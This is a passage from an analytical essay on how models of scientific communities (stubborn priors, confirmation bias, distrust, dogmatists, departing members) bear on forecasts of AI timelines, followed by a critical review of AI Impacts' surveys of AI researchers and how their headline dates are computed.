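Zollman tested the idea in networks of seven researchers by raising the maximum value of the prior parameters from 4 to as much as 7,000. A higher maximum makes the priors stronger, so researchers need more evidence to change their minds, but it doesn't change how their initial expectations are distributed. Whatever the maximum, about a sixth of the researchers begin by expecting a given method to succeed less than 25% of the time, and another sixth expect it to succeed more than 75% of the time.

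| Maximum prior parameter | Complete network | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees very quickly, and is wrong more often than the cycle | Takes longer to agree, and is the most reliable of the three networks |
| About 3,000 | Performs about as well as the cycle | Performs about as well as the complete network |
| 7,000 | Keeps testing both methods for longer, and is by far the most reliable | Often fails to agree within 10,000 rounds |

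With a maximum of 1,000, the results still look much like those for weak priors. Near 3,000, all three networks do slightly worse than the best combinations, a cycle with weak priors and a complete network with very strong priors. Zollman calls this middle region a low-risk position because the community does about equally well however its members communicate.

The seven researchers from the earlier example show why strong priors help when everyone shares their results. Suppose one of them expects the better method to succeed 60% of the time, with a prior worth 7,000 trials. After the bad first round, her estimate falls only to 57%. With a prior worth four trials, it would have fallen to 48.5%, like everyone else's. If she expects the other method to succeed less than 57% of the time, she keeps testing the better one, and her colleagues see her results.

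A colleague with equally strong but wrong priors expects the worse method to succeed 60% of the time and the better one 45%. With average luck, he needs to see about a million trials of each before he ranks them correctly. In a complete network where half the work goes into each method, that takes 300 rounds. In a cycle, he sees only his own results and those of two neighbours. If one neighbour tests the better method, he needs about 700 rounds. If neither does, he learns nothing about it and keeps his estimate of 45% until a neighbour switches to it. Several such people in a row can change their minds only one at a time, starting from the ends, and 10,000 rounds may not be enough for all of them to do so.

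Strong priors help the complete network only because its members disagree at the start. If all seven had begun with strong priors in favour of the worse method, nobody would have tested the better one, and their stubbornness would have hurt the group. Zollman draws the priors at random and treats the two methods alike, so this happens in only 1 of every 128 groups of seven. Real researchers often share teachers, textbooks and funders, which makes it much more likely that almost everyone in a field leans the same way.

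Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival views and then ends. Either limited communication or strong priors can provide it, but together they make the disagreement last too long. In his view, ulcer research might have gone better if fewer people had read Palmer's study or if more had been too stubborn to believe it. With both, doctors might still disagree about whether bacteria or acid causes ulcers.

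His measure of success requires both agreement and accuracy. A group fails if all seven members favour the worse method, but also if six favour the better method and one does not. The unanimous group has stopped collecting the evidence it needs, while the divided one is mostly right and still testing. The poor score of cycles with strong priors therefore shows that they are slow to agree, but not that most of their members are wrong.

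### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman set the success rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) varied that gap, the number of researchers and the number of trials per round. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting, mostly of the simpler version of the model. The cycle's advantage soon disappeared as the gap widened. The last two rows of the table give their results for ten researchers, next to the amount of evidence needed to tell the methods apart.

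| Success rates | Trials of each method before the gap is twice its standard error | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% and 50% | 2,000,000 | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% and 50% | 20,000 | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% and 50% | 3,200 | None |

Detecting a gap 25 times as wide takes about 1/600 as many trials. Ten researchers who share all their results can run 3,200 trials of each method in a single round, so a misleading result doesn't last long enough to do any harm.

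A larger community also reduced the cycle's advantage. With 100 researchers and the original tiny gap, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle in 100%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, nearly a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20. Smaller batches of trials increased the cycle's advantage, because researchers updated more often on short, unrepresentative runs.

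Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limited communication helps only when a problem is hard, either because the options are very similar or because data are scarce. They doubt that anyone knows which real communities are in that position. They also find it odd to recommend that people share less data exactly when data are hard to get.

Their criticism mostly does not challenge the value of transient diversity, which they found held in all the models they discussed. They prefer stubborn or exploratory researchers to isolated ones, because a stubborn researcher can still use everyone's results. However, they did not test strong priors as widely as they tested sparse networks. Strong priors probably have the same limitation as sparse networks, since they protect against misleading early results, which a community with weak priors recovers from anyway when the problem is easy.

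In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) now agrees that the difficulty of the problem is decisive, and writes that diversity has little benefit on easy problems. Zollman adds that many of the social arrangements that preserve diversity, including "unreasonably" strong opinions, delay consensus and can polarise a community. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared prior strength with other ways to avoid settling too early, including larger communities and different learning methods. They found that reducing communication is just one of several options, and that improving accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

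Experiments with people have mainly varied communication rather than prior strength, and their results are mixed. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe an experiment in which teams of six built technologies in stages. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to find the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to find them. In another experiment they cite, groups with fewer connections were generally worse at solving problems.

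### Exploring without being stubborn

Strong priors help in Zollman's model because they keep someone testing the unpopular method. The stubborn researcher thinks it is the best method available, so she does the exploring that everyone else would rather leave to others. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated features of groups, from people's inertia to errors in communication, help in the same way.

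If the benefit comes from continued testing, people can get it without holding beliefs more firmly than the evidence warrants. Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers usually choose the method with the best record but try the other one a fixed share of the time. When they try the other method often enough, sharing more information helps them, though this effect also shrinks on easier problems.

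The same rule would solve Zollman's original problem. If seven researchers each spent 5% of their trials on whichever method looked worse, that method would get 350 trials a round, or 3.5 million over 10,000 rounds. If everyone shared their results, the gap of a tenth of a percentage point between the methods would then be more than three times its standard error. Nobody would need a strong prior, and the researchers would lose very little because the two methods are almost equally good. They would lose much more if the worse option harmed patients or took up most of a laboratory's budget.

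Wu and O'Connor look for ways real institutions could do something similar. Scientists choose their own topics and have little reason to spend a career on an unpromising one. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest that funding bodies give most of their money to the leading approach but set aside smaller amounts for its rivals. Long-term grants could protect laboratories that would find it expensive to change direction. Where experts disagree about which projects are promising, funders could choose some by lottery, with better odds for the approaches that more experts favour. Wu and O'Connor also want funders to compensate people who take on risky projects, since they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

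They are wary of encouraging stubbornness itself. Mild stubbornness can help a group, but someone who never changes their mind may prevent it from ever agreeing. Stubborn experts can also damage public trust when they dispute a sound consensus, and companies can exploit the appearance of disagreement, as tobacco companies did to delay action on smoking. It is also hard to instill the right amount of stubbornness in people, and a funder can't end it on a set date the way it can end a five-year grant.

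### Which evidence about AI depends on belief

Zollman noted that the failure in his model could occur only if the evidence depended on the scientists' choices. Whether the model applies to AI timelines therefore depends on where each piece of evidence comes from.

Published capability results, such as whether an AI system completed a certain project, are largely independent of what forecasters expect. Each result also bears on both Fast and Slow, while in Zollman's model a trial of one method gives no information about the other. Wu and O'Connor point out that transient diversity may not matter much when a single test can decide between two theories. A forecaster who only reads published results therefore does not add any exploration by being stubborn. For them, a strong prior has only the advantages and disadvantages it had in the two-group example.

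Even with independent evidence, groups can still disagree if they observe different parts of it. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups choosing between two old theories of combustion. One group measured how much gas a burning substance took up, and the other measured how its mass changed. The theories initially predicted the same gas uptake but different changes in mass, and the simulated world matched the oxygen theory. When the groups shared only what each theory would predict, the gas observers came to favour the wrong theory and the mass observers the right one. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose correctly.

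People who follow AI test scores and people who follow the speed of research inside companies could separate in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to tell each other both what Fast would imply for next year's scores and how much, and in which direction, their own evidence had shifted their beliefs.

People's beliefs affect which tests get built, because someone has to think a question is worth asking before they fund a test of it. If METR had relied on programmers' impressions instead of measuring their work, it would not have discovered that AI tools had slowed them down. If everyone were sure that AI could not complete month-long projects, nobody would assemble a set of such projects to test it on, and the first system able to finish one might go unnoticed.

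Forecasters can easily mistake an untested month for a month in which nothing happened. Suppose Fast is true in the two-group example, but people check for the indicator in only half of the months. Forecasters who ignore the untested months learn at half the normal speed, so the moderates reach even odds after about 54 months instead of 27. Forecasters who count every untested month as a failure record an indicator in only 30% of months, instead of 60%. On average, they become more confident in Slow each month even though Fast is true, as they would whenever more than one month in six went untested. If that confidence leads them to run even fewer tests, they are in much the same position as the ulcer researchers.

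The people whose stubbornness could help are therefore those who build and pay for tests. Tests for new abilities need little protection, because AI companies have a commercial reason to find out whether their systems can do more and will probably keep testing even if most forecasters expect slow progress. Careful measurements of whether those abilities make real work faster may have no such sponsor, and a community can abandon them more easily.

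In Zollman's model, researchers' beliefs determine what they learn but have no effect on how well the methods work. Beliefs about AI timelines, however, can affect when AGI arrives, because they influence funding. Investors who expect AGI soon may pay for more researchers and computing power, which could bring it closer. In Davidson's model, extra research effort counts as extra trials, so a community that believed in Fast could make an early arrival more likely. If investors lost interest, AGI might come later and their pessimism would look justified. Two communities with different priors could therefore both be right, because each community's beliefs would have influenced when AGI arrived in its own world.

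Zollman also keeps each method's success rate fixed, but an AI method may improve as computing power grows, so its failure in a fair test can be out of date a few years later. A strong prior in the method's favor then helps, because people who always believed in it keep trying it and notice the improvement early. But people who rejected it on good evidence are slow to come back to it. In another simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, agents gathered evidence for one theory for 80 rounds before the world changed to fit the other. They were slow to revise their views because the new observations first had to outweigh the earlier evidence.

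Companies also decide which results other people see. Wu and O'Connor report that businesses carry out 75% of research and development in the United States and fund 72% of it. They describe a model by Wu in which a small group reads everyone else's results but keeps its own private. That group reaches the truth more often than the people who share. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it spends longer exploring poor options, and the secretive group learns from those results without doing the exploration itself. If AI companies keep their best systems for internal use, as most of the researchers in the interviews on automated AI research expected, outside forecasters could be at the same disadvantage as the people who share in Wu's model. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share their research after a set period, which would preserve some of the incentive to fund it.

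The biggest problem with relying on strong priors is that they can take too long to change. If each round of Zollman's model took a month, his simulations would last 833 years. Even with the best communication possible, the stubborn colleague who needed 300 rounds to change his mind would take 25 years. These figures are far too pessimistic as forecasts, because AI tests can arrive more often than once a month and usually distinguish the hypotheses better than the model's difference of a tenth of a percentage point does. But a community that hopes to learn about AGI before it arrives can maintain a diversity of views for only a short time. A three-year grant to keep testing an unpopular view suits that limit better than a strong prior, which has no set end date.

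## Groups that discount evidence against their view

People with strong priors can still give evidence its full weight. In the two-group example, the sceptics gave every indicator the same weight as the moderates did. People can also be firm by giving less weight to evidence against their view. Most writers on this habit, known as confirmation bias, treat it as a failing. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, added it to Zollman's model to see whether it harms groups as well as individuals.

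### Rejecting results that seem unlikely

Researchers in the model still test whichever method they expect to succeed more often. When a colleague reports a result, though, they calculate λ, the probability of exactly that result under their own beliefs. They accept the result with probability λ^*t*, where *t* is their intolerance, and otherwise ignore it. They always accept their own results. If λ is 0.05, a researcher with *t* = 0.5 accepts the result about 22% of the time, and one with *t* = 1 accepts it 5% of the time. At *t* = 0 there is no bias, and researchers accept every result.

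Under this rule, a strong prior slows learning in two ways. Suppose two researchers both expect a method to succeed half the time, but one has a prior worth 4 trials and the other has a prior worth 100. A colleague then reports 650 successes in 1,000 trials. At *t* = 0.5, the researcher with the weaker prior has about a 4% chance of accepting the report, and the one with the stronger prior has about a 1% chance. If both accept it, the researcher with the stronger prior also changes their estimate less.

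Both chances are low because any exact count out of 1,000 is improbable. Even a researcher who is certain that the success rate is 50% gives exactly 500 successes a probability of 2.5%, and so accepts that result 16% of the time. These researchers ignore most of what they hear, including results that suit them, so some of the effect may come from poor communication. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a coarser rule that largely avoids this problem. A researcher considers only which method a result favours, and is more likely to accept the result the more they believe in that method. At *t* = 0.5, someone who is 80% confident in a method accepts 89% of the results in its favour and 45% of those against it.

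Both rules had the same effect. The more intolerant the researchers were, the more often the whole group settled on the better method, because its supporters kept testing it after a misleading batch of results. More intolerant groups also took longer to agree. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, but at *t* = 0.75, a few per cent still disagreed after 30,000. Like sparse networks, the bias helped only when the problem was hard. When the two success rates were 2.5 percentage points apart, nearly every group chose correctly with or without it.

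### Why a small chance of influence matters

The results changed when Gabriel and O'Connor replaced the sliding probability with a cutoff, so that researchers discarded every result with a λ below it. Groups then often split permanently into two camps, and almost always did with the strictest cutoffs. Strict cutoffs also left fewer individuals with the right answer, although lenient ones sometimes left slightly more.

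The difference comes from people who favour the worse method. They never test the better one, so they can change their opinion of it only by accepting someone else's result. Until they do, their chance of accepting any given result stays the same. If that chance is 5%, they have only a 0.6% chance of rejecting 100 such results in a row, and once they accept one, the next will surprise them less. But if they reject every result below a cutoff, a result that falls below it today will also fall below it next year, because nothing will have changed their opinion.

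A small chance of influence guarantees agreement only in the long run. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that the two kinds of bias would have looked more alike if they had stopped their simulations at an arbitrary time. The two biases would also look more alike in forecasters if AGI arrived while the forecasters were still divided.

Forecasters who only read published evidence miss the benefit, as they do with strong priors. Suppose Fast is true and both groups in the two-group example apply the λ^*t* rule to their monthly checks, with *t* = 1. The moderates, who think Fast is 10% likely, expect an indicator to appear in 42% of months, so they count 42% of the indicators that appear and 58% of the absences. This nearly offsets the higher frequency of indicators, and the average evidence per check falls from 0.081 nats to 0.008 for the moderates and 0.0008 for the sceptics.

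In this example, the bias multiplies a group's speed of learning by the probability the group already gives to the truth, so it barely slows a group that is nearly right but almost stops a badly wrong group from learning. A cutoff is even worse, because both groups would ignore every indicator and count every absence of one if they discarded any observation they had given less than a 45% chance. They would then become steadily more confident in Slow.

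### Distrusting people who disagree

People may also discount a report because of who made it. Since the 1990s, doctors have disagreed about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, observe that both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence. In their model of this, researchers compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. The researchers know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse.

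Each researcher has a credence, meaning the probability they give to the new treatment being better. When a colleague reports a result, the researcher discounts it according to *d*, the distance between their credences, and *m*, a number that sets how quickly trust falls with distance. Their formula simplifies to:

new credence = (1 − *md*) × credence after a full update + *md* × old credence

If *md* is 1 or more, the researcher ignores the report completely.

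Suppose *m* is 2 and a new treatment's true success rate must be either 60% or 40%. Two researchers start with credences of 60% and 30% that it is the higher rate. The first tries the treatment on ten patients and it works for seven, which raises her credence to 88%. Her colleague's would rise to 68% if he trusted her fully, but he gives her result only 40% of its weight and ends at 45%. The evidence has moved both of them towards the truth, but it has also widened the gap between them from 30 points to 43, so he will give her next result only 14% of its weight.

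This can leave people stuck even when they are almost undecided. If everyone else in the group reaches 99%, a researcher at 45% is 54 points away from them and ignores all their reports. He still slightly prefers the old treatment, so he never tries the new one, gets no evidence of his own, and stays at 45% forever.

Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of groups ended up divided, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these shares too seriously because they depend on the settings. As in the results on confirmation bias, groups stay permanently split only if influence falls all the way to zero. When *m* was 1, nobody ever fully ignored anyone, and every group eventually agreed, though it took two to three times as long as with full trust. With more distrust, more people ended up with the wrong answer. The results were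 usually even worse when researchers treated a distant colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

O'Connor and Weatherall consider this kind of distrust reasonable for an individual, since people's conclusions give some clue to their judgment. *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a post on LessWrong, disputes this. The post re-creates a later model by the same two philosophers, in which people consider three unrelated questions and distrust anyone whose answers overall are far from their own. Factions formed, and a person's answer to one question came to predict their answers to the others. Everyone in the model reports honestly, so the post concludes that their mistake is to trust one another too little. One commenter replied that if people slant their reports, trusting everyone might be even worse.

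Both points apply to AI timelines. An AI company may slant its announcements, but a researcher who expects AGI in 2029 may measure things as carefully as one who expects it in 2060. Forecasters can distinguish these cases by checking whether a source has a financial interest or a record of bad data, but not by how far its beliefs are from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest doubting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, and asking neutral researchers to review the evidence for both sides.

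People can also become divided without distrusting anyone. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 people who each began with one piece of evidence, shared their best evidence honestly and updated correctly on everything they received. When people mostly met others who already agreed with them and could share a lot at each meeting, the group split into two confident camps. Limiting how much they could share left their beliefs more moderate.

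### Revising a number or revising a theory

A person can be firm about the details of a theory but flexible about whether to believe it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin's combustion model separates the two. Their "pluralist" agents assign probabilities to both the phlogiston theory, in which burning things lose mass, and the oxygen theory. "Monist" agents have a single set of estimates, which they adjust as evidence arrives.

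After every observation, agents' estimates within each theory move partway back towards the theory's original assumptions. In the experiment where the evidence changed, this meant that past observations together never carried more weight than about nine new ones. Pulling the estimates back makes it easier for agents to choose between the theories. The phlogiston theory's estimates can't fully adjust to the discovery that things gain mass when they burn, so it keeps predicting slightly worse than its rival. If its estimates could move freely, the two theories would soon predict equally well, and agents would have no further reason to switch.

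When the pluralist agents finally switched, each went through a period of uncertainty before becoming confident again. A monist agent's estimates drift, with no sign that its explanation has changed. A forecaster who moves their AGI date from 2060 to 2050 and then to 2040 may be doing the same, correcting the number after each surprise without ever asking whether a rival view had predicted the surprises better.

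What people share also matters. In another experiment, 4 agents saw the new evidence clearly while 20 received only a faint version of its crucial parts. The 20 adopted the oxygen theory when agents told each other how strongly they favoured each theory. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 adopted the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication, although their predictions improved a little.

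Hallgren and colleagues also found that monist groups who observed different things made different predictions, even though they had no rival theories. So if two camps predict different dates for AGI, that doesn't prove they hold opposing theories. The experiments cannot show whether it helps to keep considering an unpopular theory, because the agents always kept both theories and never chose what to test.

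### Dogmatists win followers whether or not they are right

In the models so far, people persuade each other with evidence. In *Dogmatism and Domination*, Lassiter studied what happens when they just talk. He placed 1,681 simulated people on a grid and divided them evenly among five positions on a scale from 1 to 5. In each conversation, the listener had at most a 5% chance of adopting the speaker's position, and less if their positions were far apart. Some people at positions 1 and 5 were dogmatists, who never changed their minds.

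When positions 1 and 5, the two ends, had equal numbers of dogmatists, each finished with about 38% of the population. When position 5 had twice as many dogmatists as position 1, it averaged more than half the population. With 1.8 times as many, it finished ahead of position 1 in more than 98% of simulations. The three middle positions, which started without dogmatists, each ended with less than 10%.

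Lassiter's model treats no position as true, so its dogmatists would win just as many followers if they were wrong. This complicates the case for stubbornness in Zollman's model, because a stubborn forecaster who produces no evidence can still attract followers. Lassiter's model also suggests that if people who take Ord's advice and hold broad timelines defer to others while people at the extremes do not, there may be no one left in the middle, even when the evidence supports that position. However, real forecasters also read evidence, which nobody in the model can do.

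### When disappointed members leave

A group can also seem to resist evidence because the members whom the evidence discouraged have left. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) models an organisation that is trying a risky policy, which will produce occasional successes if it is good and none if it is bad. Members start with different priors but update correctly on the same news. They leave when they expect to do better elsewhere, and the median remaining member decides whether to continue the policy.

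In one of their numerical examples, people's priors that the policy is good are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a good policy pays six times what they could earn outside the group. Members therefore leave once they think the policy has less than a one-in-six chance of being good. The table shows what happens as the policy keeps failing.

| Likelihood ratio against the policy | Median belief of the whole population | Share of the population who are members | Median belief among members |
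|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 50% | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 29% |

Everyone who isn't already certain becomes more pessimistic, but the median member's belief that the policy is good stops falling at about 29%, because the pessimists keep leaving. That is enough for the median member to continue, even though a safe policy would yield about 1.7 times as much as the outside option, so the organisation never gives up. Gieczewski and Kosterina call this excessive from the point of view of everyone except those who were certain from the start.

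They see the same pattern at Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a single drop of blood. Many disillusioned employees and board members left before they could form a majority against its founder, and the company turned to fraud. But they also describe Moderna in 2016 as having lost top staff and kept its true believers, and Moderna later developed a successful COVID-19 vaccine. When sceptics leave a group, its confidence therefore becomes less informative, but their departure doesn't show that the group is wrong.

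A forecasting group can lose members in the same way, since people who come to think AGI is distant have less reason to spend time forecasting it. Suppose five members give Fast a 60% chance and five give it 20%, and then evidence arrives that is twice as likely under Slow as under Fast. The first five fall to 43% and the others to 11%. If the second five then leave, the group's average rises from 40% to 43%, even though everyone has become less confident in Fast. The remaining members now all agree, so an observer who sees only the published forecasts would think the group had converged on a slightly higher estimate.

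### Telling the mechanisms apart

A strong prior can look like bias when changes in belief are measured in percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves one person from 50% to 60% and another from 1% to about 1.5%. Both have given the evidence the same weight, although the second person seems to have ignored it. Comparing changes in odds is therefore a better way to look for bias.

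Even then, a small change might mean a person interprets the evidence differently, as Ben did in the earlier example. To rule this out, researchers can ask forecasters, before a result is known, how likely it would be under each hypothesis. Suppose a sceptic gives Fast a 10% chance and says in advance that a result would be three times as likely under Fast as under Slow. If the result arrives, they should move to 25%. If they move only to 15%, they have treated the result as only about 1.6 times as likely under Fast, so they have either discounted it or changed their mind about what it means. If they had said in advance that the result was equally likely under both hypotheses, they would be right not to move at all.

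Other observations would help to separate the mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Discounting surprising results | People move less than their own advance likelihoods imply, whoever reports the result |
| Distrusting opponents | The same result moves people less when it carries an opponent's name |
| Hearing mostly from allies | The camps move closer together once both have read the same body of evidence |
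| Following dogmatists | Forecasts move towards those of the people who never change their minds, even when there is no news |
| Departures | The group's median holds steady or rises while its individual members' forecasts fall |

Researchers could test for distrust directly by showing forecasters the same result attributed to randomly chosen sources. To detect whether people are leaving the group, they would need each person's forecasts over time, including forecasts from those who have left. A published median isn't enough, because it can stay the same even when everyone has changed their mind, if the most doubtful people have left.

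## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. No other survey has tracked the profession's beliefs about timelines for so long. The set of respondents differs each time, so the surveys are better evidence of what the profession believed in those years than of how individual researchers came to their views.

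For decades before these surveys, people had been predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions and found that over a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later traced the second finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Collections of published predictions also overrepresent striking views, because people who hold them are more likely to publish.

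Survey researchers reduce that problem by choosing whom to ask. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

### Samples, wording and dates

AI Impacts invites to its surveys everyone it can contact who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. It asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, even if no one adopts it. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

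| Survey | Respondents | Publication venues | Date with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 |

The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the change from 2016 to 2022 was larger than it looks, because the expected wait shortened from 45 years to 37. The 2023 survey followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also report that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027.

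In December 2024, 1,580 researchers responded to the fourth survey. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

Most invited researchers don't respond. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the response rate was 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. It also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so this difference in response rates probably makes the published date slightly too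 late.

Some researchers also decline to take part because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined because many questions took the perspective of people worried about human extinction (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). His objection mainly concerns the results on risk, but the timeline estimates could also be biased if many people who share his views declined.

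### How separate answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates its 50% date from three points given by each respondent. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give the probability of HLMI by each. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year to produce a combined curve, which respondents do not see. The 50% date is the year in which that curve reaches 50%.

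Adamczewski re-examined these steps using the 2023 data. The curve-fitting can badly distort individual answers. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But better curves made little difference to the combined forecast.

The choice between mean and median made a much bigger difference. Suppose five researchers give HLMI by 2050 chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 38% and their median is 10%. The mean suggests that the group thinks HLMI by 2050 is fairly likely, although three of the five think it very unlikely. In the survey data, the median probability is below the mean for early years and above it for later ones, so a forecast built from medians shows less uncertainty about when automation will happen.

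| What Adamczewski combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about all tasks, using means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Answers about all occupations, using means | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both sets of answers, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for all occupations at 2116, slightly later than in Adamczewski's table. He has very low confidence that medians are better than means here. He is much more confident that anyone reporting the survey should show how far respondents disagree. His table supports this, since the same questionnaires can yield a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2110.

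A single date can also exaggerate how much opinion has changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. Yet for 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, it moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The shape of the curves probably explains part of this difference. The combined probability for all occupations takes more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%, and where the curve is that flat, a change of a few percentage points can shift the date by decades. Comparing two surveys' probabilities for the same year would better measure how much the profession had learned.

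### What framing effects imply about priors

The puzzling gap between forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median answers from 2023 show that the format of the question also affects forecasts.

| Question | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 20 | 30% |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% |

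Each cell comes from a different random group of respondents, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. But the typical person asked for a date put even odds on HLMI within 20 years, while the typical person asked for a probability gave it 30%. These odds differ by a factor of 2.3, about as much as ten monthly indicators would shift them in the two-group example. The odds for tasks (30%) and occupations (2%) differ by a factor of 21, equivalent to more than three years of indicators.

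The framing effects suggest that many respondents had no settled distribution over these dates and worked one out when surveyed, since someone who already had a distribution in mind would use it for both kinds of answer. The effects can't show how strong a respondent's prior is, because prior strength concerns the response to evidence, and a change of wording is not evidence about AI.

The gap between tasks and occupations has other possible explanations. Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made automation seem further off. Some people may also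 have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. A researcher with a firm prior could give different dates if they thought the questions described different events.

That defence is weaker for the difference between asking for dates and asking for probabilities, because both questions are about the same event. The regularity of the effects also doesn't show that respondents' beliefs are firm. If people build their answers from cues in the question, the same cues will produce the same gap in every survey.

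At least half of the respondents who were asked how likely all occupations were to be automated within ten years answered 0%. Taken literally, that is the strongest possible prior, because no evidence could shift it. Most of them probably rounded down from a small number, but 0.1% and 0.0001% both round to zero, and the second takes far more evidence to overcome. The survey therefore doesn't measure how firmly the most sceptical researchers hold their views.

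Researchers could test this directly by asking the same person both questions, pointing out any contradiction and seeing which answer they change. They could then show that person a new AI result and measure how much their odds change. Someone with a weak prior would change their odds a lot in response to good evidence, while someone with no prior might change theirs just as much if the survey only reworded the question.

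### Whether respondents converged

When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. Different wordings account for some of this spread, but people who answered the same question also disagreed widely. When asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely, about 15% of respondents said seven or fewer and about 15% said fifty or more.

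Researchers were polarised on when all occupations would be automated. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average would describe the views of very few people. Opinion on HLMI never split so clearly into two groups.

The researchers seem not to have noticed how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, about 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". People who underestimate disagreement in their field have less reason to ask whether their colleagues know something they don't.

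Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved much earlier, but the surveys do not show that individual forecasts moved closer together. The published graph has a thinner band around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 one, which could be mistaken for convergence. Grace and colleagues explain that the band measures uncertainty about the average view, and that it shrank because more people answered. With nearly four times as many respondents, such a band would be about half as wide even if opinions were as scattered as before.

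Even the shift in the combined forecast does not prove that individual researchers updated. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect HLMI before 2050 and 60 expect it later. Another 60 people then enter the field, of whom 45 expect it before 2050. Now 85 of 160 researchers expect it before 2050, so the median has crossed that date although nobody has changed their mind. The field is growing fast, and AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues it drew from in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion, but turnover within each venue could still have shifted the median.

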